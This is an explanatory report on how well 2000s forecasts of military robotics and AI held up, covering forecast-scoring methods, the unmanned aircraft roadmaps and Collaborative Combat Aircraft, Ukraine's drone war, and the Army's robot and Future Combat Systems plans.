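# How well did 2000s forecasts of military robotics and machine intelligence hold up?

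## What was forecast in the 2000s, and how can a forecast be scored?

In the 2000s, military planners, roboticists, futurists and AI researchers published predictions of when machines such as robot soldiers, pilotless combat aircraft, household robots, driverless cars and computers as intelligent as people would arrive. Many of the predicted dates have now passed. The forecasts are hard to score, partly because they took different forms and partly because "it happened" can mean anything from one successful test to a machine in every army.

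Around 2000, most of the military robotics and machine intelligence being forecast was a long way off. Kevin Meiners, a Pentagon intelligence official, told a conference covered by FlightGlobal that American forces had about 30 drones in 1991 and expected more than 200 by 2005. The drones mostly did reconnaissance. Unmanned combat aircraft were a research project. According to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *X-45 Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle (UCAV)*, the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA wanted to show that such an aircraft was feasible, for missions after 2010. In AI, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Alan Turing had estimated in 1950 that by 2000 computers would have a 30% pass rate on his test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. No program could do that by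 2000. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) places Turing's estimate at the start of a long line of confident and contradictory ones.

### Targets, plans and predictions

Some of the best-known dates of the period are in *Public Law 106–398*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 2000. It set the armed forces a goal of making one-third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and one-third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The Pentagon published a series of roadmaps for unmanned systems, with timetables that ran about 25 years ahead. In expert surveys, organisers ask many specialists when something will happen and report the middle answer or the spread. Futurists such as Ray Kurzweil wrote lists of dated claims under their own names, and a few forecasters gave personal probability distributions, which spread one person's belief over many years (for instance, a 10%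 chance of human-level AI by 2025, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100).

These statements should not all be combined into one percentage score. The 2000 law is worded as a goal ("It shall be a goal"), and a goal is neither true nor false. The armed forces can meet it or miss it, and a miss may show only that Congress deliberately set an ambitious target. But targets turn into predictions as people repeat them. At that same conference, Meiners told the audience that Congress "says" a third of deep-strike aircraft "will be unmanned" in ten years. From then on, it is reasonable to ask whether the people repeating the number believed it.

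The roadmaps are harder to score. At a briefing on one edition, the Department of Defense (2003) said it was meant to give senior decision-makers options and the services a direction, and in the 2007 edition the department also wrote of guiding investment. The 2005 edition had a timetable of missions that put unmanned aerial refuelling, for example, in 2015–20. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* (2005) called that edition a "forecast and plan", but Dyke Weatherington, the official who presented it, told reporters that it was "not a budget document" and did not direct "anybody to do anything".

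Armstrong and Sotala treat a plan as a conditional prediction that it will work if someone decides to carry it out. If nobody funds the plan, the prediction goes untested. That is fair to the engineers, but it can excuse almost anything, since a planner can blame nearly every late programme on money. It is sensible to score a plan twice, once for whether the thing existed on the date and once for whether it existed given the funding that the plan assumed. An officer who used the 2005 timetable to decide how many crewed tankers to buy needed the first score.

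A plain prediction needs no such allowance, because we can check it against what happens. Armstrong and Sotala quote one from Kurzweil: "A computer will pass the Turing test by 2029".

### How close is close enough?

Scorers allow a hit window around the forecast date, since few people would call a 2005 forecast for 2015 wrong because the event came in 2016. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, set the window at 30% of the horizon either way, where the horizon is the number of years from when the forecast was made to the date it names. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) had used the same margin in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. The 2005 forecast has a ten-year horizon, so the margin is three years and any date from 2012 to 2018 is a hit.

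The rule gives a wider window to forecasts that look further ahead. A forecast made in 2000 for 2030 gets nine years on each side, so it counts as a hit if the event happens at any time from 2021 to 2039, which is generous. But an event that happens before the window counts as a miss. If someone wrote in 2005 that a machine would exist "by 2015" and it appeared in 2010, the forecast would be wrong under the rule even though it was correct as written.

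A hit window yields only yes or no. To see how late things ran, one can divide the time an event took by the time the forecaster allowed for it:

$$\text{delay ratio} = \frac{\text{year it happened} - \text{year of the forecast}}{\text{year forecast} - \text{year of the forecast}}$$

If the 2005 forecast for 2015 came true in 2020, the delay ratio is 15/10, or 1.5. The 30% window means a delay ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. Mullins used the simpler signed error in years, which would be +5 in this example. The advantage of the ratio is that being five years late counts for more on a five-year forecast than on a thirty-year one.

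Both measures can be calculated only for events that have happened. If the 2005 forecast for 2015 is still unfulfilled in December 2026, we know only that its delay ratio will be at least 2.1. An average over the fulfilled forecasts leaves out the worst cases, so it should be reported with the number of unfulfilled forecasts.

### What counts as having happened?

Mullins distinguishes predicting that flying cars would exist by 2010, which was right because developers had built some by then, from predicting that they would be commonplace, which was wrong. The same distinction applies to military forecasts, where decades can pass between building a system and using it.

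Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored forecasts by technological readiness. They counted a technology as real if any technologically developed country had brought it to technology readiness level 8, which on the standard nine-level scale means a complete system that has passed its tests. They also counted a technology if it was on sale as a product or in operational use, "even if experimental". They argue that fielding, meaning regular use by military units, depends on whether a war or some other pressing need arises, and that a forecaster of technology should not have to forecast wars as well. This is a reasonable position for someone who manages a research budget, as both of them did in some form at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, but it is much less helpful to someone who wants to know what armies would look like.

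They also gave partial credit, on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") through 0.5 to 1 ("entirely true"). Mullins similarly counted a forecast as partly realised if, for example, the forecaster expected solar cells to reach 40% efficiency and they reached 36%. Partial credit seems right for numbers, but it is riskier for loosely worded claims because they nearly always contain something that came half true.

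One forecast on Kott and Perconti's list, that a robotic ground vehicle will be used as a scout by 2020, shows how much depends on these choices. They drew it from two books, a 1991 novel by the army intelligence officer Ralph Peters and a 2000 study by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution.

The forecast counts as correct if a demonstration is enough. Nine of Kott and Perconti's experts scored it two years before its deadline. Seven gave it full credit, one gave 0.7 and one gave 0.3.

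If the forecast is scored by whether the technology was fielded, the result depends on what "vehicle" and "scout" mean. American soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq sent small remote-controlled robots into caves and buildings to look around, and if those count as scouts, the forecast was correct. If a scout has to drive ahead of a unit to find the enemy, there is little evidence that the forecast came true. *Bots on the ground* (2020), a journal article on unmanned ground vehicles, cites a 2018 news report that Russia had confirmed its armed robot tank was in Syria. Kott and Perconti would accept a combat trial of that sort, but it is still short of regular use, so the forecast earns about half credit at most under this definition.

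If wide use is the test, the forecast missed. O'Hanlon (2018) wrote in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* that robots had improved greatly but remained in "niche areas" and had generally not displaced earlier systems. The subtitle of *Bots on the ground*, published in the deadline year, still described the revolution in ground robots as "impending", with a question mark.

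So the same forecast of about ten words can get full marks, perhaps half marks, or nothing, and none of these scores is a mistake. A headline accuracy figure for military forecasts means little unless readers know which test the scorer used.

### Scoring probabilities

If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, that doesn't prove the forecast wrong. But many forecasts together can be checked for calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier checked a series of 85 rain forecasts this way. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. They were overconfident, though it did rain more often when they gave higher probabilities.

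Brier's lasting contribution is a score that combines calibration with boldness. In the modern form, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, it is

$$B = \frac{(q_1 - x_1)^2 + (q_2 - x_2)^2 + \dots + (q_n - x_n)^2}{n}$$

where $B$ is the Brier score, $n$ is the number of forecasts, $q_1$ is the probability that the forecaster stated for the first event, and $x_1$ is 1 if that event happened and 0 if it did not, and so on down the list. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version ran from 0 to 2.)

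Suppose that in 2005 someone estimated the chances of three developments by 2015 as 80% for armed drones in regular use, 60% for a driverless taxi service and 10% for human-level AI. Only the drones arrived. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, which average about 0.14. A person who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25.

If someone believes the probability is $p$ but states $q$, the formula gives them an expected score of $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. Only the first term depends on what they state, and it is zero when $q = p$, so both exaggerating and hedging make the expected score worse.

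Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past long-range forecasts that Open Philanthropy could learn from and found that forecasters rarely gave the numerical probabilities a Brier score requires. A scorer could read every "will" as 100%, but then each forecast scores either 0 or 1, and the average is just the share that failed. Kott and Perconti did something close to this when they cut caveats, so that a statement like "it is possible, if research goes well, that X will be available" became "X will be available". They had to ignore O'Hanlon's long discussion of his uncertainties, which is one reason they declined to rank the forecasters.

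### Where scoring goes wrong

Forecasts are often hard to score because their wording is vague. One 1964 forecast listed by Muehlhauser was that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear how many services count as "many", or whether a chess computer has a high IQ. By contrast, anyone can check a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. Mullins found that about 41% of the 435 forecasts in the study needed moderate or heavy interpretation before anyone could check them. For example, a 1964 panel expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, and the checkers were unsure what the panel meant, since the bazooka dates from 1942.

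Many forecasts about military robotics are too vague to score. Gilmore, in *Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned Systems*, reported Weatherington's view that AI "may one day" produce "thinking" unmanned systems. This forecast has no deadline, so it can never be proved false. O'Hanlon's scale is better but still imprecise. In 2000 he expected "high" progress in robotics, and in 2018 he raised the grade to "revolutionary", while admitting that the terms are subjective. Open Philanthropy avoids this vagueness by giving its staff a template for predicting, with X% confidence, that a stated event will happen by a stated time.

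A track record needs a comparison, such as a simple extrapolation of the existing trend, because even a precise forecast can be easy to get right. Muehlhauser points out that anyone can be right by predicting that world population will exceed five billion in ten years, and perfectly calibrated by predicting coin flips at 50%. Brier made such a comparison for rain forecasts. On his original scale, where lower is better, ten real forecasts scored 0.19, and stating the actual frequency of rain every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecasters knew something about individual days.

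Selective memory is another problem, because people cite whichever hits or bad misses support their view of long-range forecasting. Kott and Perconti note that the press celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014 as highly accurate fifty years later, but they knew of no one who had counted how many were right. The only protection is to fix the list of forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Even then, some selection remains because not every forecast can be verified. Mullins could verify 435 of 761 usable forecasts, and the rest may not have done equally well.

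Omissions are harder to score because there is no prediction to check. A forecaster could get every item on a list right and still fail to mention the development that mattered most. O'Hanlon acknowledges that he expected great advances in computers but did not adequately anticipate how vulnerable they would make armed forces to cyberattack, which he thinks may be the most consequential change of the period. Kott and Perconti call the failure to count such misses perhaps the most profound limitation of their study. To count them, someone would have to list the important developments without looking at the forecasts, then check how many the forecasters had named. Making that list would also require a lot of judgement.

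Some forecasts have not yet reached their dates, including the 2005 roadmap, which runs to 2030, and Kurzweil's prediction about the Turing test, which is set for 2029. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks made predictions with dates as late as 2050. *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019) began his yearly review of them, which adds comments beside the original wording without changing it. Interim scores need some care because a claim that something will happen "by 2029" can come true early but cannot fail until the date has passed, so a count taken in 2026 will favour optimists. The same count will disadvantage a sceptic who wrote "not before 2050", since that claim could already have failed but cannot succeed until 2050.

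## Did unmanned aircraft take over combat missions on schedule?

The United States moved much of its military reconnaissance to unmanned aircraft at about the time planners expected. Crewed aircraft still flew air-to-air combat missions and strikes through strong air defences. The best-known target of the period was to make one-third of the deep-strike fleet unmanned by 2010, but none of it was unmanned by then. The Predator and Reaper over Iraq and Afghanistan, and later small attack drones in Ukraine, did change warfare, but they were slower and cheaper than the aircraft in the plans.

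### A third of the deep-strike fleet

In section 220 of a 2000 law, the U.S. Congress set a goal of fielding "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" so that one-third of the "operational deep strike force aircraft fleet" would be unmanned by 2010 and one-third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Congress set aside $100 million for DARPA to build demonstrators with the military services. The military missed the aircraft target, and the Army missed the ground vehicle target too.

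The aircraft target applied only to the deep-strike fleet. Congress defined this fleet as the F-117s and B-2s planned for 2010, which were the stealth aircraft meant to go in first, plus at least 30 unmanned aircraft that could get through "fully operational enemy air defense systems". The Air Force had roughly 50 F-117s and 21 B-2s in 2000, so a third of the combined fleet would have been about 36 unmanned aircraft. The unmanned aircraft also had to be recoverable and reusable, which rules out cruise missiles and one-way drones. The Predator and Reaper don't qualify either, because they are slow propeller aircraft that a modern air defence system can easily shoot down.

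In 2010 the armed forces had no publicly acknowledged aircraft that met the definition. The crewed fleet had shrunk to 20 B-2s after the Air Force retired the F-117 and lost a B-2 in a crash, both in 2008, so even ten unmanned aircraft would have made up a third of the combined fleet. The armed forces missed the target completely, and the officials who had soon begun repeating it as a prediction were wrong.

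### The 2005 timetable

Five years after the law, the Office of the Secretary of Defense published a much more detailed schedule in its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005). A chart gives a date for unmanned aircraft to enter operations in each of eleven missions, but the roadmap says only that they "may eventually supplement" crewed aircraft. A fair test is therefore whether American forces regularly used any unmanned aircraft for the mission by the end of the forecast window, which is a much lower bar than taking the mission over.

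| Mission | Window | What happened | In regular US use by the end of the window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication relay | 2005–10 | Global Hawks carried relay equipment over Afghanistan | Roughly (about 2011) |
| Suppression of air defences | 2005–10 | Two X-45A prototypes flew simulated attacks in 2005 | No |
| Signals intelligence | 2010–15 | A new version of Global Hawk entered service in 2011 | Yes |
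| Maritime patrol | 2010–15 | The Navy's Triton first deployed in 2020 | No, about five years late |
| Penetrating strike | 2010–15 | The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2006 | No |
| Aerial refuelling | 2015–20 | A prototype tanker refuelled a fighter in 2021 | No |
| Combined strike and suppression | 2015–20 | The same 2006 cancellation removed the planned aircraft | No |
| Surveillance and battle management | 2020–25 | The Air Force looked to satellites and crewed aircraft | No |
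| Air-to-air combat | 2020–25 | Two types first flew in 2025 and fired missiles in 2026 | No |
| Airlift | 2025–30 | Only small cargo drones have seen use | Window still open |
| Combined strike, suppression and air-to-air combat | 2025–30 | No unmanned aircraft does all three | Window still open |

Nine of the eleven windows have closed. The planners had divided the missions into those for aircraft that carry equipment and stay up for a long time and those for aircraft that deliver weapons. Among the missions whose windows have closed, American forces put unmanned aircraft into three of the five endurance missions, one of them well behind schedule, and none of the four weapon-delivery missions. The planners foresaw that the weapon-delivery missions would be harder. They wrote that these missions depended on greater autonomy, because a combat aircraft has to make many decisions in a short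 time.

Even the forecasts that came true did so only in part. The Triton, a naval relative of the Global Hawk, was supposed to take up maritime patrol by 2015. It deployed in 2020, which is 15 years after 2005 instead of 10, a delay ratio of 1.5. The Navy did not declare it operational until 2023. Because the Navy had been flying a Global Hawk over the Gulf as a demonstration since 2009, a scorer who accepts trials could count the forecast as fulfilled early. But the crewed P-8 replaced most of the old patrol planes, and the Triton works alongside it.

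The roadmap forecast that automated refuelling would be ready for fielding in 2010–15. In April 2015 the X-47B, an unmanned Navy test aircraft, took on fuel in flight from a crewed tanker, so the technology existed on time, but nobody fielded it. The roadmap also forecast that unmanned aircraft would work as tankers by 2020. Boeing's prototype for the Navy's MQ-25 first passed fuel to a fighter in June 2021. In 2025 the Navy was still preparing the production version for its first flight, which puts the delay ratio at 1.3 or more. The MQ-25 is also a small carrier-based tanker and will not replace the Air Force's large KC-135s.

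The planners expected unmanned aircraft to take over battle management from the E-3 AWACS and the E-8 Joint STARS, the large radar planes that track aircraft and ground vehicles. The Air Force retired the last E-8 in 2023 without an unmanned aircraft to replace it, and began moving the job of tracking ground vehicles to satellites. It chose another crewed plane, the E-7, to replace the E-3, but the Pentagon tried to cancel the E-7 in 2025, partly in favour of satellites. The planners were right that the work could be done with nobody aboard, but they expected aircraft to do it rather than satellites.

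The forecast for airlift has four years left, but replacing the C-17 with unmanned aircraft by 2030 looks out of reach. The planners thought the main obstacles to unmanned airlift were psychological and diplomatic, since passengers would have to board a plane with no crew and foreign governments would have to let it land. Carrying only cargo is easier. The Marines tested an unmanned K-MAX helicopter for resupply in 2000–02, and K-MAXs carried supplies to outposts in Afghanistan from 2011 to 2014.

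### From J-UCAS to Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Three of the failed forecasts depended on a single programme, the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems (J-UCAS). Planners used it as their example for suppression of air defences, for penetrating strike and for the two combined. J-UCAS grew out of research that Congress funded in 2000, when Congress also told the Navy to look for an aircraft with "maximum commonality" with the Air Force's. Boeing's X-45A first flew in 2002 and dropped a guided bomb in a test in 2004. In 2005 two X-45As flew together against simulated air defences. At that point the roadmap's date for suppression, 2005–10, was ambitious but not unreasonable.

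The Pentagon ended J-UCAS in early 2006, about six months after it released the roadmap. The Air Force turned to a new long-range bomber, and the Navy kept a smaller project to test whether a tailless unmanned jet could operate from a carrier. Northrop Grumman's X-47B, of which only two were built, flew in 2011 and landed on the carrier *George H.W. Bush* in July 2013, a task that is very difficult for human pilots. The Navy argued for years over whether the successor should be a stealthy bomber or a surveillance aircraft, and in 2016 settled on a tanker, which became the MQ-25.

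The three J-UCAS forecasts missed their dates. It is hard to say whether they would have met them with the funding the plan assumed. The X-47B is decent evidence that the flying was close to schedule, since it landed on a ship and refuelled within the roadmap's dates. But it never dropped a weapon, and the Navy never tested it against an enemy jamming its communications, which was the hard part of the mission.

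The Air Force returned to the idea with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), jet drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. The programme has little direct connection to J-UCAS. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) traces it to about a decade of experiments with autonomy software and modular aircraft. In 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril, a defence start-up, to build the first versions. General Atomics' YFQ-42A flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October, just inside the forecast window for air-to-air combat.

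The YFQ-44A and YFQ-42A have each fired a missile, though not at a real aircraft. In mid-2026 a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120, the standard American radar-guided air-to-air missile, at what the Air Force called a "digital target" over the Mojave Desert. Anduril's Mark Shushnar told Breaking Defense (2026) that the company's software received a target track, an operator ordered the attack and the aircraft fired "as instructed". The Air Force stressed that a human would have to make any decision to shoot. At the end of November, the YFQ-42A fired a missile from its internal weapons bay. According to Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, this was the first internal launch by an aircraft of this kind, and it matters because carrying missiles under the wings makes a stealthy aircraft easier to see on radar.

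Turkey and Australia had already gone further in late 2025, when each used an unmanned jet to shoot down a target drone with a radar-guided missile. Under the rule that a technology counts once any advanced country has it working, the forecast of unmanned air-to-air combat by 2025 was at least partly correct.

The American aircraft are on order but not in regular service. In *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the U.S. Air Force announced production of both types in 2026, with more than 150 aircraft planned by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. Three companies are still competing to supply the main software that will fly them, and the Air Force plans to choose one by summer 2027. The budget request for fiscal 2027 is $1.431 billion, up from $891 million in 2026, according to Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat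 Aircraft by 2031*.

In September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced a bigger goal, which Stassis (2026) reported in *Vengeance and Fury* as at least 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032. If the earlier figure of about 150 by 2030 still holds, the Air Force would have to add about 350 in roughly two years. This is the same kind of target as the one from 2000, but this time aircraft are in production.

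If the first CCAs enter service in 2030, the air-to-air row will have a delay ratio of 1.25, measured to the end of its window. That is within the 30% margin, so a scorer could count the forecast as a hit, but this would be generous because the 2005 chart showed unmanned aircraft starting to do the work of the F-15 and F-16. The Air Force told Congress in 2025 that CCAs were an enhancement to crewed fighters, not a replacement. The notional plan for 1,000 CCAs assumed two for each of about 500 advanced crewed fighters.

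Some people doubted the date from the start. *Air Combat Without Fighter Pilots?*, a short 2005 notice in Air & Space Forces Magazine, called it a "surprise" that unmanned air combat might come as early as 2020, because most had thought it "much further out". The notice didn't name these sceptics, but their expectation was more accurate than the date on the chart.

### What grew instead

While the J-UCAS program was coming to an end, the Predator was in such demand that the Air Force could not train crews fast enough. *Unmanned Future Plotted*, a 2005 article about the roadmap, includes an *Aviation Week* report that the Predator training squadron would graduate only 15 pilots per class over the following year. Coalition drones had flown about 100,000 hours over Iraq and Afghanistan by September 2004, and more than 400,000 by October 2006. By 2009 the Air Force was training more pilots for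 unmanned aircraft than for fighters and bombers combined, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009).

Unmanned aircraft were useful mainly because they could stay over an area for long periods. General David Deptula, then the Air Force's head of intelligence, said it took 6,000 hours of Predator flying to find Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, who was killed in 2006. Two F-16s then delivered the bombs in six minutes. The Predator and the larger Reaper also carried their own missiles, and by the magazine's account Air Force drones contributed to roughly half the effective strikes on al-Qaeda's global leadership.

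Most of the growth in the number of unmanned aircraft came from much smaller machines. The Pentagon bought 775 unmanned aircraft in 2008, and more than 700 were Ravens, which a soldier launches by hand to look over the next hill. By about 2010 it owned around 7,500 unmanned aircraft, up from fewer than 200 in 2002. A forecast made in 2000 of a huge increase in military drones would have been correct if it hadn't specified what they would do.

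This success seems to have made the next forecasts worse. In 2009 the Air Force published its own plan, which forecast that drones of the Reaper's size would suppress air defences and evacuate the wounded within a decade, and that a replacement for the Reaper would arrive by 2020. The Reaper had done well where nobody could shoot it down, but the planners expected drones of its size to work in defended airspace. Trevithick (2026) reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* that the Air Force was still seeking 500 new drones to succeed the Reaper in September 2026. The forecast of a replacement by 2020 therefore already has a delay ratio above 1.5.

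The war in Ukraine is the larger surprise. Since 2022 both sides have built huge numbers of first-person-view drones, small quadcopters carrying explosives that an operator wearing video goggles steers into a target. They often cost a few hundred dollars. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million of them in 2025, nearly 6,000 times as many drones as the Pentagon bought in 2008. Early that year Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian officer and member of parliament, attributed about 70% of casualties on both sides to drones. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that over 80% of Russian targets were destroyed by drones. Both percentages come from one side in the war, and one covers casualties while the other covers targets, but outside analysts have also ranked drones above artillery as a cause of losses.

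Ukraine carries out penetrating strikes with long-range one-way drones, which hit refineries and air bases hundreds of kilometres inside Russia, though none of these drones would count under the definition Congress wrote in 2000. Their warheads are small and Russian defences shoot many of them down, but Ukraine can accept the losses.

The planners of 2005 had most of the ideas behind small attack drones. They wrote that small drones could solve problems that were "unaffordable" with larger aircraft. They recommended buying commercial technology and treating drones as "consumables", and they argued that "a 50 percent solution tomorrow" was often better than a near-perfect one in ten years. One experimental project in the roadmap, DARPA's Long Gun, was a cheap armed drone that would circle an area, look for a target and dive on it once a human had approved. Yet the mission chart has no row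 for small attack drones, probably because it is organised by the crewed aircraft that each new drone would supplement, and no crewed aircraft did what a first-person-view drone does.

### Why the combat jets came late

Lack of money is a weak explanation for the cancellation of J-UCAS, which lost its funding during a boom in drone spending. Air & Space Forces Magazine put Pentagon spending on unmanned aircraft at about $2 billion a year in 2005, compared with $3 billion for the whole of the 1990s. By 2009 the department expected to spend $28 billion by 2015, more than in the previous half-century. The cancellation reflected a choice to spend the money on other drones.

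Many people blame the pilots who run the Air Force for the delay, and there is some evidence for this, but the service did not simply oppose drones. The magazine's 2009 article called culture perhaps the greatest challenge, and described Academy cadets who were excited about flying the F-22 and resigned to the arrival of drones. General John Jumper, the outgoing Chief of Staff, said in 2005 that he was reluctant to give up air-to-air combat until a drone could match "the greatest trained pilots in the world", but he saw no obstacle once it could. In 2009 the Air Force trained more drone pilots than fighter and bomber pilots.

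The Air Force also had a cost argument for keeping pilots in large aircraft. Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman, a senior acquisition official, said at a 2005 seminar that the Air Force's analysis favoured including a pilot "if it's big enough to hold a man." Removing the pilot saves the weight and cost of an ejection seat, displays and life support. But the designer then has to add secure communications, so that only the owner can control an armed aircraft, and equipment to avoid collisions. For a drone as large as a fighter, Hoffman thought the savings and the extra costs cancelled out in the near term.

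Cost figures from the time supported him. An average drone cost about $8,000 per pound of payload capacity, while the F-35 was expected to cost $7,300. The $5,500 figure for J-UCAS was only a goal. According to the roadmap itself, cost was no longer an advantage unique to unmanned vehicles.

Twenty years later, the Air Force estimates that a CCA might cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter. This doesn't quite refute Hoffman, who was comparing aircraft of similar size, because a CCA is smaller than a fighter and relies on one nearby for some decisions. However, his argument as reported left out a large saving. Fighter pilots have to fly constantly to stay in practice, which wears out aircraft. CCA operators can do much of their training in simulation, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this could lower maintenance costs. The one-third figure is an official's estimate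 for aircraft that have barely entered production, and early estimates for military aircraft tend to be low.

Data links were a harder problem to solve. In 2009 the Predator and Reaper still used commercial, unencrypted satellite links, which was tolerable because the Taliban had little ability to jam them. An aircraft attacking modern air defences would face enemy jamming, and one used for electronic attack would also be doing its own. The Office of the Secretary of Defense explained in an appendix to the roadmap that an unmanned jammer might cut itself off from its operators. It would then need to recognise unfamiliar radar behaviour alone, which trained crews could do and software could not. The Office concluded that such aircraft could not completely replace crewed ones "in the foreseeable future", yet the chart put suppression of air defences in 2005–10. Suppression also includes bombing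 radars, so the chart and the appendix don't strictly contradict each other, but the appendix gave good reason to choose a later date. The Navy ultimately replaced its EA-6B jammer with the EA-18G, which carries a crew of two.

In Ukraine, jamming does not always stop drones. Both sides jam heavily, and operators respond by changing frequencies, steering some drones through a long fibre-optic cable, and accepting that they will lose many. Such losses are affordable when a drone costs a few hundred dollars, but they would be ruinous with stealth jets.

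Wartime demand is the explanation that best fits the whole record. When the Pentagon asked its regional commanders in 2004 what they wanted from drones of every size, they ranked reconnaissance first. They were fighting insurgents who had no air force, so they had little need for a stealthy unmanned bomber. The Predator and Raven helped them every day. Ukraine bought drones it could build by the million to make up for its shortages of shells and aircraft. American demand for the CCA is a response to China, whose long-range missiles and air defences have made planners want more combat aircraft than they can afford with pilots in them. The roadmap based its capability dates on trends in technology. Those trends were a reasonable guide to when an unmanned jet could land on a ship, but could not be used to predict which wars the United States would be fighting by then.

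## Did robots replace soldiers and crewed vehicles on the ground?

By December 2026 no army had replaced its infantry or its tanks with robots. American forces used thousands of small remote-controlled robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, mostly against roadside bombs, and Ukraine now sends ground robots on about a thousand missions a day, mostly to carry supplies. People steer nearly all of these machines. The officials who expected robot infantry and driverless military convoys by 2015 were more than a decade too early. The United States also aimed to make a third of its ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015 and still hasn't done so.

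### Robot infantry by 2015

In 2003 Project Alpha, a small team at U.S. Joint Forces Command, studied what it called "tactical autonomous combatants". The team defined the term broadly enough to include a reconnaissance aircraft or a truck that delivered supplies by itself, according to *Robotics Concepts Take Shape*, an article from AFCEA, a military communications association. The team suggested in its report that autonomous, networked robots might be "the norm rather than the exception" by 2025.

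Gordon Johnson, who led the study, argued that machines do not get tired or take cover from artillery. A human unit usually stops being effective after losing about 35% of its strength, but an enemy would have to destroy every robot. He also said that the machines would not replace humans, and that the military should use them only if they were at least as good as people, saved lives and cost less.

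Read as a firm prediction, without the word "might", the forecast for 2025 was half right at best. By 2025, unmanned machines were normal equipment in Ukraine and Ukrainian units shared information over a common network, but operators controlled most of the machines. In the American army, ground robots were still specialist equipment.

Forecasts in the newspapers had nearer dates. In February 2005 Tim Weiner reported in the New York Times that the Pentagon expected robots to be a major fighting force within a decade. Johnson now expected them to be capable of "many infantry missions" by 2015. Charles Shoemaker, who ran the robotics office at the Army Research Laboratory, expected robot convoys to find their way through woods and cities within ten years. But Robert Finkelstein, who headed a military robotics firm, said a robot that fights like a soldier could take until 2035.

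The Pentagon's forecast and Johnson's were both wrong. Robots were clearing bombs in 2015, but people did the rest of the infantry's work. The Army had put guns on a version of the Talon, a 100-pound tracked robot, and sent three to Iraq in 2007. There is no public record of soldiers firing them in combat.

Shoemaker's forecast did better if a demonstration counts as fulfilling it. In January 2014, a year before the forecast's deadline, the Army and Lockheed Martin ran a convoy of self-driving trucks through mock city streets at Fort Hood in Texas. But the Army did not put such convoys into regular use. In August 2026 it was still buying new technology for autonomous supply vehicles, as Singsit (2026) reported in *American Rheinmetall to deliver hybrid‑powered UGVs to US Army*. If only regular use counts, the forecast has a delay ratio of at least 2.1.

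Finkelstein's forecast looks the most sensible of the four, though 2035 has not arrived yet. It was also the safest, because "could take until 2035" is hard to prove wrong.

Others in the field were equally hopeful. Popular Science's *Robots Go to War*, from December 2005, opened by forecasting that within ten years infantry would go into battle with autonomous robots close behind. Sebastian Thrun, whose team had just won a desert race for driverless vehicles, thought a version of its car could be ready for military convoys almost immediately. Scott Myers, president of the company that built the Army's experimental vehicles, said the vehicles could do 60% of a human scout's job and would do 90% by 2010. Myers was selling the vehicles, and nobody could check either percentage without a list of a scout's tasks.

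Shoemaker told the magazine that in less than 20 years the Army would have robots for jobs ranging from patrolling a storage area to very difficult reconnaissance. Patrol robots arrived quickly, and were guarding part of the government's nuclear test site in Nevada by the end of 2010. Autonomous reconnaissance over rough ground under fire had not arrived by 2025. The magazine's writer was more cautious about weapons, and said a robot that could pick out and attack enemies by itself was "decades away".

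### Future Combat Systems

Much of this optimism depended on Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan to rebuild itself around lighter vehicles. In the Washington Post article *The Army's $200 Billion Makeover*, Klein (2007) described it as a family of 14 weapons, drones, robots, sensors and combat vehicles connected by a wireless network. The Army planned a unit of 2,245 soldiers and 151 robots, or about one robot for every 15 soldiers. Even the most ambitious plan of the period was therefore for an army made up overwhelmingly of people.

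The programme included three kinds of ground robot. The smallest weighed under 30 pounds, and a soldier could carry it in a backpack and send it into a sewer or a cave. The MULE, a 2.5-ton vehicle, would carry about 2,000 pounds of equipment for infantry squads. The third, an armed vehicle of about five tons, would have an automatic cannon and missiles, which a soldier would fire by remote control.

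The Army gave itself about twelve years from the programme's launch in 2003 to field a brigade with this equipment, which depended on about 50 critical technologies. Paul Francis, who followed the programme for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, pointed out that a new tank could take 10 to 15 years and involved about five such technologies. In 2007 he thought the programme's technologies were only reaching the point where they should have been in 2003. Boeing, one of the two lead contractors, insisted that they were "maturing right on track".

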